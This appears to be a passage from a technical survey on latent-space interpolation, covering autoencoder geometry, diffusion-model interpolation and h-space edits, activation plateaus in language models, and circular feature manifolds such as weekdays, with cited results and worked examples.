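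Zhang's arithmetic is no more decisive. Adding the latents of two sentences about animals tended to give other sentences about animals, although for some pairs of role and content, less than 50% of the outputs kept the pair. Subtracting the latent of "the water is warm" from that of "water vapor is invisible" gave sentences about rocks and quartz. This result fits both the cone account, which doesn't guarantee that subtraction keeps the shared part, and additive factorisation, which predicts that the shared part will disappear because the two vectors for water cancel.

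In the most informative test in the thesis, Zhang tried to change a sentence's verb and keep the rest. Zhang fitted a decision tree to distinguish latents of "cause" sentences from latents of "mean" sentences, then moved a latent from one group to the other by changing its numbers one after another. The verb changed as intended in 71% of 100 cases. But when the starting sentence was "fire causes chemical change", the subject and object changed too, with outputs including "smoke can cause harm to organisms" and "waste means igneous metal". Zhang acknowledges that the regions for different pairs overlap a good deal, even though the model received role labels during training.

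### Measuring paths through the decoder

To separate the parts better, Zhang next froze an autoencoder and added an invertible network that converts its latents into a new space and back. The added network needn't change any reconstruction, but a straight path in the new space is generally a curve in the old one. Whether a path is straight therefore depends on the coordinates used for the latents.

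Riemannian geometry offers a measure of distance that doesn't depend on them. Let J be the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output number changes with each latent number. A small step dz in latent space changes the output by about J·dz, and the squared length of this change is dzᵀJᵀJ dz. The matrix JᵀJ is called the pullback metric, because it carries distances between outputs back to the latent space. The length of a path γ is then

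∫₀¹ ‖J·γ′(t)‖ dt,

and the shortest path between two latents is a geodesic.

For example, suppose a latent consists of a distance r and an angle θ, and the decoder draws a dot at that distance and angle from the centre of a page. A small change in θ moves the dot r times as far, so JᵀJ is diagonal with entries 1 and r². Between the endpoints r = 1, θ = 0° and r = 1, θ = 90°, the straight latent path keeps r at 1, so the dot travels along a quarter circle of length 1.57. The geodesic moves the dot in a straight line of length 1.41, which is 10% shorter. In latent space this path bends, with r falling to 0.71 halfway.

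Two papers from 2017 seem to disagree about how much this matters in real models. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) found "surprisingly little curvature" in VAEs trained on faces and house numbers. It concludes that straight latent paths are close to geodesics and suggests this may be why interpolations look plausible. Low curvature alone doesn't guarantee that straight latent paths are close to geodesics, since the page in the example is completely flat and the straight latent path still isn't the shortest. *Latent Space Oddity* (Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg, 2017), which also studied VAEs, found that using the decoder's metric significantly improved both distances and interpolations.

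The most likely explanation is how they treat uncertainty. A VAE's decoder gives a mean and a standard deviation for each pixel. With Jacobians J_μ and J_σ for the two, the average metric is

J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ.

If the decoder becomes less certain away from the training data, the second term lengthens paths through empty regions, so geodesics bend around them. Arvanitidis and colleagues found that ordinary decoders estimate this uncertainty poorly, and they designed one that estimates it better. A study that used only the mean, or an ordinary decoder's uncertainty estimates, could miss most of the bending.

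The choice of data and endpoints probably matters too. Michelis and Becker trained a VAE with two-dimensional latents on four handwritten digits and used the improved uncertainty estimate. They deliberately drew straight paths in the directions where the output changes fastest, then searched for shorter curves between the same endpoints. The curves were 10.2% shorter on average, about the same as in the example of the dot. The true difference may be larger, because their search doesn't always find the shortest curve, but it should be smaller for typical paths. Part of the disagreement may also be about words, since one could call a 10% difference either small or significant.

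The result also depends on what the researcher treats as the output. When Michelis and Becker measured distance by a classifier's probabilities for each digit instead of by pixels, the shortest path went through as few digits as possible. The researcher therefore partly decides whether the path from one digit to another "should" pass through others.

In *Realism Index*, Struski, Tabor and colleagues (2019) multiply JᵀJ by a factor that grows as latents become less likely. They trained a GAN on faces with latents drawn from a crescent-shaped distribution. The straight path between the tips of the crescent left the distribution and often produced faces with visible flaws, while the optimised path followed the crescent and produced better faces. Struski and colleagues chose the crescent shape, so the straight path's failure is unrelated to how faces break down into parts.

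We can't tell from the lengths of geodesics whether latents factorise additively, meaning that they are sums of part vectors. Suppose they do, and we scramble them with an invertible network and unscramble them just before the decoder. Corresponding paths would have the same length under the decoder's metric, but the scrambled latents would no longer be sums of part vectors.

Recent work mostly uses the decoder's geometry to build better interpolation paths. *Enforcing Latent Euclidean Geometry in Single-Cell VAEs for Manifold Interpolation* (2025) trains VAEs so that straight paths in latent space follow the cell data. *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds* (2025) instead computes geodesics on the surface that an autoencoder's latents occupy. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) applies a learned metric to language-model activations. It starts from the straight path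 and adds a learned offset that shrinks to zero at both endpoints. An optional penalty discourages paths through regions where activations are rare.

Another approach changes the shape of the latent space. In *Beyond Gaussian Bottlenecks*, Bond, Melanlioglu and colleagues (2026) compress the activations of a vision transformer into latents that lie on many small spheres, because the activations already lie close to a sphere. This improved estimates of depth and camera position over an ordinary VAE, especially under strong compression. Bond and colleagues also argue that separate spheres favour composition, since two inputs can share attributes on some spheres and differ on others. Better depth estimates don't test this claim. A test would need to change a single attribute of a scene, such as the camera's position, and check whether the latents change on only some of the spheres.

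## Results in diffusion models

In a diffusion model, one can interpolate the starting noise, the activations inside the network, partly noised versions of two images at a later step, or the text embeddings (the vectors into which a text encoder converts the prompts). In models such as Stable Diffusion, one can also interpolate compressed images. An autoencoder compresses each image to a smaller grid of numbers, the diffusion model generates such a grid instead of pixels, and a decoder converts the grid to pixels.

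### The same photographs, mixed in different places

*Smooth Diffusion* (Guo, Xu et al., 2023) compared several of these options on the same pairs of photographs. Mixing the compressed grids gave something close to a pixel cross-fade, with a lot of detail missing. Adding noise to both photographs, mixing them and denoising the mixture gave very blurred images with 50 denoising steps and better but still poor ones with 200. Spherical interpolation between the starting noises, which were recovered by inversion, gave images that fluctuated along the path and sometimes contained things in neither photograph, such as grassland.

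Some arithmetic helps to explain the difference. A partly noised grid is

√α·x + √(1−α)·ε,

where x is the clean grid, ε is noise, and α falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the noise increases. The midpoint of two such grids therefore contains the average of the two clean ones, at strength √α. When there is little noise, the network receives a cross-fade and cleans it up. When there is a lot, it receives hardly any of the cross-fade and has to make up most of the picture, which may be where the grassland came from. Mixing the compressed grids is the extreme case, with α = 1. As Saito and Matsubara (2025) point out in *Be Tangential to Manifold*, the autoencoder's purpose is compression rather than representing meaning, so there is little reason to expect coherent transitions there.

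If the starting noises are random samples, we can predict that the in-between images will be plausible. With the correction that Bodin and colleagues derived, the midpoint of two independent latents has exactly the same distribution as a new random latent. A model that usually generates good images from random noise must therefore usually generate good images from midpoints, regardless of what it has learned about the things in them. We only need to test whether the images change gradually and whether the middle ones resemble the endpoints.

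### Training for gradual change

Guo and colleagues trained a diffusion model so that its images would change gradually as the starting noise changed. Ideally, a change of a given size in the noise would always change the final image by a proportional amount. But training runs only one denoising step at a time, so they applied this requirement to each step separately, using a penalty similar to StyleGAN2's path-length penalty. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with this penalty on 625,000 captioned images.

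To measure the effect, they took 500 captions, drew two random noise samples for each and generated nine images between them. They then computed the pixel distance between neighbouring images and the standard deviation of these distances along each path. Fine-tuning reduced the average standard deviation from 38.6 to 16.5, while FID improved slightly, from 12.7 to 12.1. A penalty ten times stronger reduced the standard deviation to 11.5 but raised FID to 17.4.

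A pixel cross-fade would score a perfect zero on this measure because all its steps are the same size. The penalty also doesn't refer to objects or attributes. The improvement therefore shows that much of the original model's unevenness came from its training, which is a reason not to treat uneven paths as evidence about concepts.

Some of the paper's other examples bear more directly on compositionality. With the original model, a small change to the prompt, such as replacing cream with strawberries, could also alter the style of the cake. The smoothed model left the rest of the picture unchanged. If this held generally, smoothness would help keep attributes separate, but Guo and colleagues show only selected images.

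### Morphing and per-image tuning

Morphing methods are designed to produce a good transition between two photographs by any means available. IMPUS, one of the main methods, fits a text embedding to each photograph and fine-tunes the network on the photographs. It then interpolates linearly between the embeddings and spherically between the noisy latents. DiffMorpher has a similar design but also interpolates the network's attention maps, as Landolsi and Kahl describe.

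Fine-tuning on the two endpoint photographs trains the layers that turn a mixed state into an image, so a coherent morph may reflect what those layers learned rather than how the original model represented the photographs. The text embeddings also supply image content at every point on the path, as the class names probably did in the tests by Bodin and colleagues.

The use of attention suggests that information about a photograph is spread over several of the network's states. When only the noise is interpolated, the network computes the other states from the mixed noise, and they may not end up halfway between the originals. Interpolating noise alone can therefore fail even if the network has good intermediate states. Interpolating noise, text and attention together can succeed, but this does not show that any one of them is well organised.

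### Searching for a better path

Another approach is to leave the network alone and search for a better path. Yu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Density Geodesics in Image Diffusion Latent Space*, defined the length of a path γ as

∫₀¹ ‖γ′(t)‖ / p(γ(t)) dt,

where p is the probability density of the latents. A stretch through a region that is twice as dense counts as half as long, so the shortest path prefers likely images. A diffusion model doesn't give p directly, but it estimates the direction in which log p rises fastest, called the score, and that is enough to improve a path step by step.

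The method was tested in Stable Diffusion 2.1 at noise step 600 of 1,000. It starts from a spherical path and moves the intermediate points in 400 steps, returning them to the sphere after each one. It is called training-free because the network's weights stay fixed, but it still fits a text embedding to each photograph in 500 steps.

The table gives results for 100 pairs of animals or human faces, with 17 frames per path. Total change is the sum of the LPIPS distances between neighbouring frames, and unevenness is their standard deviation. Image quality is measured by TOPIQ, a score designed to match human ratings, and higher scores are better.

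| Method | Training of the weights | FID | Total change | Unevenness | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoiseDiffusion (adds noise to the mixture) | None | 71.9 | 2.51 | 0.117 | 0.700 |
| AID (interpolates attention) | None | 86.3 | 2.71 | 0.181 | 0.699 |
| IMPUS | On the photographs | 25.8 | 1.86 | 0.065 | 0.622 |
| DiffMorpher | On the photographs | 32.9 | 1.20 | 0.018 | 0.686 |
| Smooth Diffusion | On a large dataset | 30.8 | 0.90 | 0.027 | 0.571 |
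| Spherical starting path | None | 24.7 | 0.87 | 0.032 | 0.584 |
| Density geodesic | None | 33.9 | 0.96 | 0.016 | 0.607 |

The search halved the unevenness and slightly improved image quality, but it worsened FID and increased the total change. The same happened on Yu and colleagues' other two sets of photographs, although the gain in evenness was smaller on one of them. The plain spherical path had the best FID and the least total change in the table, which suggests that the noise level and the fitted text embeddings account for much of the method's performance. They calculated FID by comparing the generated images with the input photographs, and they warn that the score is unreliable for sets this small. NoiseDiffusion and AID have the best image quality, but their images are less closely related to the inputs, so the ranking depends on which property matters more.

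Yu and colleagues also made 40 short synthetic videos in which a single attribute of an object or scene changed, such as colour, size or camera angle. They concluded that many of the videos nearly follow density geodesics, because perturbing or smoothing a video's sequence of frames moved it further from a geodesic. This is useful evidence about paths through real in-between images, but because each video changes only one attribute, it doesn't show whether a change of colour takes the same form for a cube and a sphere.

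Saito and Matsubara object to using density as a guide because the most probable images often look over-smoothed. Stable Diffusion's failure at the origin is an extreme example. They instead measure the length of a path by how much the score changes along it. Suppose likely images lie near a line, and their distance y from it is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The score then points back to the line with magnitude y/σ². Moving parallel to the line leaves the score unchanged, while moving away changes it by 1/σ² per unit of distance. The shortest path therefore runs along the line or parallel to it and doesn't drift towards the densest region.

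Saito and Matsubara report more natural interpolations than earlier methods on images and video frames. Yu and colleagues' results don't clearly show the over-smoothing, though, since their search slightly raised image quality. *Walking the Score Manifold* (2026) speeds up the score-based approach by training a network to correct a straight path. The right definition of length may also depend on the sampler. *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes different definitions for deterministic and random denoising.

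These methods are all designed to improve the path between two images, and none of them separates a dog's colour from its pose. To find evidence about whether the model represents such attributes separately, we need changes to one attribute that work the same way on many images.

### Edits that add and transfer

The best-known evidence of this kind comes from 2022, when the leading diffusion models denoised images with a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input to a small grid in stages and then expands it again. Skip connections copy information from the shrinking stages directly to the expanding ones. In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) edited the activation at the narrowest point, which they call h-space. In their models of 256 × 256 images, it is an 8 × 8 grid with 512 numbers per cell. The U-Net has one such activation per denoising step,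 so an edit is a series of displacements, Δh.

To find the displacements for a smile, they kept the diffusion model fixed and used CLIP, the pair of image and text encoders described earlier. They minimised

1 − cos(ΔI, ΔT),

where ΔI is the change in the picture's CLIP embedding and ΔT is the change from the embedding of "face" to that of "smiling face". A second term kept the picture close to the original.

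Kwon and colleagues report that adding Δh during ordinary denoising has little effect. Each step uses the model's noise prediction twice, to estimate the clean image and to work out how much noise should remain. Changing the prediction alters these two results in opposite directions, so the changes nearly cancel. Kwon and colleagues therefore used the edited activation for the first calculation and the original activation for the second. A researcher who patched mixtures into h-space in the usual way might see almost no change and mistake this for a plateau.

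With this procedure, a displacement that they had found for one face also made other faces smile. Scaling it changed the strength of the smile, and reversing it worked even though they had not trained for that. They added displacements for "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal" in various combinations, and the faces showed the combined changes. The method even produced smiling poodles and Yorkshire terriers, which rarely smile in the training photographs. (A later section covers controlled tests of new combinations.)

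These results bear on composition much more directly than a morph does. If states factorise additively, a smile should be the same displacement on every face, and displacements for different attributes should add up. Kwon and colleagues found roughly this, but there are several reasons for caution:

- They demonstrated adding and transferring edits with example images and gave no success rates. Their study with 80 participants compared the edits with those of another method, DiffusionCLIP, and didn't test additivity.
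- For most experiments, including the sums, they used a small network that calculates a displacement from the current activation. The displacement could therefore differ between faces. Averaging it over 20 images gave nearly the same results for ordinary attributes, but the match was looser for changes outside the training data, such as turning a face into a Pixar character.
- They chose displacements for their effect on the output. This doesn't show that the network puts a real smiling face at the edited state, so it is weaker evidence than comparing the activations of matched photographs.
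- Random displacements of the same size also gave realistic images. What counts as evidence is that the intended attribute changed, since the realism comes easily.

The skip connections are a further complication, because h-space doesn't determine the whole image. Jeong's *Training-Free Content Injection Using H-Space in Diffusion Models* gradually blends the h-space activation of one image into the generation of another, which is close to an interpolation test. The method has to normalise the mixture and adjust the skip connections to match it, because otherwise they would still carry information about the original image, much as the unpatched positions did when Janiak and colleagues interpolated between unrelated prompts.

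In *RemEdit*, Adhikarla and Davison (2026) argue that straight displacements often take the activation away from natural images, so they train a small network to follow curved paths instead. For smiles, their method scores 92.4% on preserving the picture's layout, against 87.9% for Kwon and colleagues' method, and 0.198 against 0.190 on matching the requested change. The gains are modest, and the curved paths may account for only part of them, because *RemEdit* also uses more detailed prompts and a different way of blending edits.

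### From h-space back to the noise

In *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models through the Lens of Riemannian Geometry*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) used h-space to find meaningful directions in the noisy latents. They measured a small change to a noisy latent by how far it moves the h-space activation at a single step, and looked for the directions to which h-space responds most. This involves only part of the network. A decoder's pullback metric, as used for VAEs, would require the Jacobian of the whole denoising process, which takes a lot of computation because the process may chain 100 steps, as *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains. Park and colleagues' measure assumes that ordinary distances in h-space are meaningful. Because that assumption is based on the earlier editing results, the measure does not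 independently confirm them.

Moving a latent once along one of these directions at the start of denoising changed attributes such as age or species. Moving it 40% of the way through changed finer attributes, such as facial expression or the colour of a nose. Some attributes changed together. For example, adding a beard to a woman's face also made it male, presumably because the training data contain few bearded women. In Stable Diffusion, some directions caused abrupt changes.

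Park and colleagues reused a direction on another image by converting it to a displacement in h-space, projecting that displacement onto the second image's own main directions, and converting the result back. This worked consistently at the start of denoising but poorly 40% of the way through. They also found that the main directions of 15 images diverged from one another as denoising went on.

This seems to conflict with the finding that one displacement makes many faces smile, since those edits covered about the first half of denoising. But the projection discards any part of the displacement outside the second image's main directions, so a transfer could fail even if the original displacement would have worked. Park and colleagues also picked directions by how strongly h-space responds, without requiring each direction to correspond to a single attribute. Their result is better evidence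 that sensitivity varies between images than that attributes don't combine additively.

### Transformers and flow matching

Many newer image generators have no U-Net. Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses a transformer and is trained by flow matching, in which the noisy version of a grid x is (1 − s)·x + s·ε for a noise level s. The midpoint of two such noisy grids still contains a cross-fade of the two original grids, now at strength 1 − s. The findings about unusual noise also carry over. Bodin and colleagues tested them in Stable Diffusion 3, and Landolsi and Kahl tested them in version 3.5.

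The h-space results transfer less readily to diffusion transformers, which have no comparable bottleneck. Park and colleagues left open whether transformers contain a space with similar properties, and this still seems unresolved. Recent work such as *RemEdit* and *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026), which uses h-space to guide artistic style, relies on U-Nets.

The search for displacements doesn't require a U-Net, so one could repeat it at any layer of a transformer, but the choice of layer would matter. When Kwon and colleagues tried other layers of their U-Net, displacements in the first six hardly changed the image, those in the layers next to the narrowest one worked only with difficult tuning, and those in most later layers produced severe artefacts.

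## Results in language models: gradual change and sudden switches

A language model's output often hardly changes along most of a path between two activations, then changes quickly within a short stretch. The flat stretches are called plateaus, and the set of states around an activation that give nearly the same output is called its stable region. *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (Nonaka, 2026) formally defines the plateau of an activation as the set of states that can be reached from it without the output ever moving more than a chosen distance r from its original value. By this definition, every continuous network has plateaus, even an untrained one, because small enough changes always have small effects. The important properties are therefore how large the plateaus are and how sharply they end.

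### Plateaus around real activations in GPT-2

Heimersheim and Mendel ran GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, on ten-token pieces of web text. They took the last token's activation after the first layer and rotated it in random directions, keeping its length constant. The next-token probabilities barely changed until the activation had rotated by about 40°. When they started instead from artificial points, drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations, the probabilities began to change immediately. So these plateaus of nearly constant output surround activations that come from text, but not every point with similar statistics.

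Across the plane through three real activations, which includes the straight path between each pair, each activation had its own output plateau, and the output changed faster between plateaus.

Part of this pattern could come from the measurement. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found that the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives a step-shaped curve even when one moves an activation in a straight line just before the model converts it into token scores, where no layers remain to create a plateau. But Heimersheim and Mendel also found plateaus in the distance between late-layer activations, which doesn't depend on the conversion into probabilities. When they altered the activation at the twelfth layer instead of the second, the difference between real and random activations disappeared, so the layers in between must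 produce most of it.

### Which prompts switch and which blend

Janiak and colleagues interpolated between six hand-written pairs of prompts in Qwen2-0.5B. The prompts in each pair differ only in the last word.

| Shared beginning | Last words | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| The house at the end of the street was | very / in | Sudden |
| He suddenly looked at his watch and realized he | was / had | Sudden |
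| And then she picked up the phone to call | her / him | Sudden |
| She opened the dusty book and a cloud of | mist / dust | Gradual |
| In the quiet library, students flipped through pages | of / in | Gradual |
| The hiker reached the peak and admired the | breathtaking / spectacular | Gradual |

They conclude that similar prompts probably share a stable region and that dissimilar ones occupy different regions. They report that a larger set of prompt pairs, filtered by how sharply the output changed, supports this. But similarity in meaning doesn't fully explain the results for the six pairs. "Her" and "him" are close in meaning, yet the output switches suddenly between them. The model's top prediction is "mom" after "her" and a full stop after "him", presumably because "her" can also be a possessive. The switch may therefore depend more on what is likely to come next than on what the word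 means. "Pages of" and "pages in" fit this explanation less well, since they should also have rather different continuations.

The curves also show only the shape of the change, because Janiak and colleagues divided each distance by the total change along the path. "Mist" and "dust" may simply have nearby activations, and any smooth function looks straight over a short enough distance. (Weekdays and ages, which have a natural order, are a separate case that a later section covers.)

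A broader test used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. The typical curve had two plateaus and a switch, and the switch was sharper in larger models of both the Qwen2 and OLMo families. Greater depth may explain part of this, since OLMo-7B has 32 layers and OLMo-1B has 16. But depth can't explain any difference between the two larger Qwen2 models, which both have 28 layers.

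Training also sharpened OLMo's curves, which were nearly straight with random weights. The sharpening levelled off earlier in the 1B model than in the 7B model. Janiak and colleagues also took planes through three real activations and coloured each point according to which of the three activations' outputs its own output most resembled. In OLMo-7B, the colours blended smoothly at the start of training but formed solid patches with narrow borders after hundreds of billions of tokens. In some planes, a patch seemed to split in two during training.

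These patches are much larger than the cells on which a network's simplest units behave linearly. In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of last-layer units changed sign between the two ends of a path, but the output usually crossed only one boundary.

Janiak and colleagues mention similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, "with a notable exception of Gemma". They give no data for Gemma and don't say which version they tried, so the exception is hard to interpret.

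### How many mild layers make a sharp switch

In Qwen2-1.5B, patching after the seventh layer gave smoother curves than patching after the first, but the smoother curves still had a clear jump. Shinkle and Heimersheim examined this effect of depth in 2025 in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. According to Nonaka's summary of their results, plateaus become more pronounced when more layers lie between the patched activation and the measurement, and the feed-forward blocks contribute most. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary between them, and early layers did this more strongly than late ones.

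To find which component causes the plateaus, they replaced the output of every attention block with its average over the whole path, so that attention could no longer respond to the changing activation. This hardly changed the curves, but doing the same to the feed-forward blocks removed the plateaus.

This result wasn't guaranteed, because attention could also have produced plateaus. Attention converts scores for earlier tokens into weights that add up to one, so a token's weight stays near zero while its score is far below the others and near one once its score is far above them.

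The plateaus that persisted without layer normalisation come from a version of this model that other researchers made by removing the normalisation and then fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, other components could have taken over some of the normalisation's role, so a model trained without it from the start would be a better test.

The feed-forward blocks were most sensitive to small changes in their input at the same point on the path where the output switched. A weak effect of this kind in each layer is enough to produce a sharp switch. Let r be how far a state has moved from A's state towards B's, as a share of the distance between them, and suppose that each layer changes it to

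r′ = r + 0.2·r(1 − r)(2r − 1).

This rule is invented, but it has the right general form. It leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 where they are, moves anything between 0 and 0.5 towards 0, and moves anything between 0.5 and 1 towards 1. It never moves a state by more than 2% of the distance.

| r at the start | After 1 layer | After 10 | After 20 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
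| 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

After one layer, the curve looks almost straight, since its steepest slope is only 1.1. Each layer multiplies the slope at the midpoint by 1.1, so after 30 layers it is 1.1³⁰, or about 17. Near the ends the factor is 0.8, so the slope there falls almost to zero over the same 30 layers. Real layers also add new information and don't keep states on a line, but the slopes multiply in the same way.

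A tendency for each layer's update to reverse part of the previous layer's update may contribute to plateaus in some models, but it can't be necessary for them. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found this tendency in five of seven families of open models. It is absent at the beginning of training and develops later, as plateaus do. But they didn't find it in GPT-2 or Phi, both of which have plateaus according to the earlier experiments, and they did find it in Gemma, the family that Janiak and colleagues describe as an exception.

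### Activations assembled from features

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation as a constant plus a weighted sum of a few feature vectors, chosen from a learned collection of thousands. If activations were nothing more than such sums, we could assemble artificial ones from features and expect later layers to respond to them as they do to real ones. Giglemiani and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Small by taking the active features of a real activation and replacing them with others at the same strengths. They did this in three ways:

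- choosing the new features at random
- matching how often each original feature is active
- matching how often the strongest feature is active, and also reproducing the angles between it and the others

They then moved real activations towards these artificial ones and recorded where the late-layer activation changed fastest. In one version every step had the same length, and in the other each step covered 1% of the path. The table gives the average step at which the change was fastest.

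| Target | Steps of equal length | Steps of 1% of the path |
|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41 | 52 |
| Features with matched angles | 43 | 56 |
| Features with matched frequencies | 50 | 57 |
| Features chosen at random | 51 | 55 |
| Random point with realistic mean and covariance | 52 | 65 |

Giglemiani and colleagues conclude from the results with equal steps that real activations are not just a "bag" of features and that the relations between features matter. But they point out that these results depend partly on the distance to the target, and the artificial activations with matched angles were closer to the starting points than those with matched frequencies. The version with steps of 1% is ordinary interpolation and removes this effect. In this version, features chosen at random did about as well as features with matched angles, so it gives little support for the conclusion.

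A second experiment supports it better. Giglemiani and colleagues started from the artificial activations and moved away in random directions. Real activations had clearly flatter plateaus than any of the artificial ones. Even artificial activations with matched angles had plateaus no flatter than those of random points, and those with matched frequencies had less flat ones. The sparse autoencoder's errors explained little of the difference between real and artificial activations.

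This doesn't show that addition is the wrong rule for combining features, because additive factorisation is a claim about combinations that occur, and an arbitrary set of features may not correspond to any text. During training, for example, the model may never have had to handle a sum of features for Python code, river names and apologies. A fairer test would combine features that are often active together, which Giglemiani and colleagues leave for later work.

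### Plateaus in larger models

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found similar regions in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They moved around a circle through the directions of two activations, keeping the activation's length constant, and measured how fast the state several layers later changed. Between two activations from real text, the speed rose to a peak, which they call a velocity barrier. Between two artificial activations with a realistic mean and covariance, they generally found no barrier.

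Finlayson and colleagues then used the height of the barrier to tell real pairs from the artificial ones. The real pair had the higher barrier about 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%. The difference took more than one layer to appear, which fits the idea that many small effects add up. In Llama, they measured it between layers 16 and 19, well before the model converts its final state into probabilities.

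They also moved Llama's activations along the direction from its average state for English text to its average state for Chinese text. The activations passed from one region of low speed, where the model's top prediction was usually an English token, to another, where it was usually a Chinese one. The regions therefore match a recognisable feature of the output, its language, although that is a much broader category than the meaning of a word.

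*Evidence for feature specific error correction in LLMs* reports plateaus in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, including Gemma-2-9B. The earlier exception evidently doesn't apply to every Gemma model or every way of measuring plateaus.

The paper's main result concerns the shape of the plateaus. Take two concept directions, such as wealth and gender, and scale each so that the plateau ends at a distance of 1. The researchers fitted the plateau's edge for mixtures of the two with

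xᵖ + yᵖ = 1,

where x and y are the distances moved in each direction. If p is 2, the edge is part of a circle and only the total distance matters. If p is larger, mixtures have to go further than pure directions before the output changes. The median was 2.3 for pairs of concept directions, and about 2.0 for directions made from differences between random prompts.

At p = 2.3, an equal mixture has to go about 5% farther than a pure direction (2^(1/2 − 1/2.3) ≈ 1.05). This difference is small, but it was consistent across models, layers and ways of measuring the output. The true value of p may be higher, because the concept directions are only estimates of the features the model uses. In a small artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as the researchers turned the directions away from the features.

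### What might cause the plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel were looking for error correction. If a model represents more features than it has dimensions, the feature directions can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature slightly disturbs the readings of others. Theoretical work suggests that the layers must remove these small errors before they build up. A layer that ignored small feature values and kept large ones would produce a plateau around each valid combination of features. The values of p above 2 fit this account, which predicts that pure feature directions have more effect than mixtures. But the paper that measured them also offers other explanations, such as general robustness learned in training, or layers that return activations to a surface on which natural activations lie.

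In a comment on Heimersheim and Mendel's post, Lawrence Chan gave a simpler explanation. A model that predicts text well must give similar outputs for similar inputs, so real activations should have plateaus around them whether or not the model packs in extra features. Training puts no such pressure on states that never occur. This seems to explain why training would produce plateaus, but Heimersheim replied that it doesn't explain how the model achieves this insensitivity, and that some form of error correction still seems necessary.

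Plateau boundaries could also be decision boundaries for the next token. *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (Zavatone-Veth, Yang and Rubinfien, 2023) found that networks trained to classify images spread out the points near the boundary between two classes. Next-token prediction is also a kind of classification, with each token in the vocabulary as a class. The "her" and "him" pair and the lack of plateaus in untrained models both fit this explanation better than one based on meaning. Prompts that differ in meaning but have the same likely next word could help test it. If the late-layer activations still switched suddenly between them, that would favour regions based on meaning.

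Another possibility is that the paths leave the states the model normally produces. Heimersheim and Mendel acknowledged that their results might just mean "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution". This could explain fast changes in the middle of a path, since the midpoint of two unrelated activations is unusual. It explains the flat ends less well, because turning an activation 40° in a random direction also gives an unusual state but barely changes the output. Finlayson and colleagues' artificial pairs are further evidence against it, since the points between them are also unusual but there is generally no barrier.

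These explanations overlap, because layers that correct errors would learn to discard differences that don't affect the next token. There is fairly strong evidence that training makes later layers reduce small departures from real activations, but much weaker evidence that each region corresponds to a distinct meaning.

### A sudden switch with additive states

Each of these explanations can hold even if the states at the patched layer are just sums of part vectors. In the toy network from earlier, the path from the red square at (3, 1) to the blue square at (1, 1) is (3 − 2t, 1), and the states factorise exactly. Suppose 30 later layers process the colour according to the invented rule above. The output is then 99% red at t = 0.4, where the state is (2.2, 1), and 99% blue at t = 0.6, where the state is (1.8, 1).

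Even without extra layers, a steady change in token scores can look like a switch in the probabilities. In a simplified model, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows that moving an activation by α along a concept direction multiplies the probability of each token z by exp(α·M(z)), where M(z) is a fixed score for how strongly the token is associated with the concept. The probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found the corresponding pattern in practice. Moving activations further towards a persona changed the log-odds of matching behaviour roughly linearly, so the probability of that behaviour followed an S-shaped curve.

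Gemma-2-9B shows plateaus and signs of addition at the same layer. In one example from *Evidence for feature specific error correction in LLMs*, the researchers moved an early activation towards both "poverty" and "female". Given the prompt "The other day I met someone who", the model then wrote a story about a homeless woman. One example is weak evidence for additive states, but it illustrates that a model can have plateaus and still respond sensibly to a sum of concept directions.

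## Results where a feature lies on a curve or a surface

Some straight paths fail because the values of a concept don't lie along a line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that language models' activations for weekdays and for months lie in circles. To check that later layers use the circle for weekdays, they replaced a model's representation of the day with a point on it. Researchers call such a curve a feature manifold. The term also covers surfaces, which occur when a concept varies in two ways.

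When a network represents days as points on a circle, the midpoint of a straight path between two days can lie far from all of those points, as calculated earlier. This can happen even if the network combines days with other concepts by simple addition. Several studies from 2026 compare straight paths with paths that follow the curve.

### Weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama

The most detailed comparison is *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, which Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues published in May 2026. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at the last token at layer 28, near the end of the network. They then did the following:

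1. Average the activations of all questions with the same answer. Wednesday's average includes "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday".
2. Keep only the 64 directions in which the activations vary most.
3. Draw a smooth curve (a cubic spline) exactly through the averages. It is a closed loop for weekdays and months and an open curve for letters and ages.
4. Fit a second curve in the same way through the average output distributions, to represent the model's natural outputs.
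5. For each pair of answers, patch 50 points from the straight path, and 50 from the curve, into 16 different prompts, and average the outputs.

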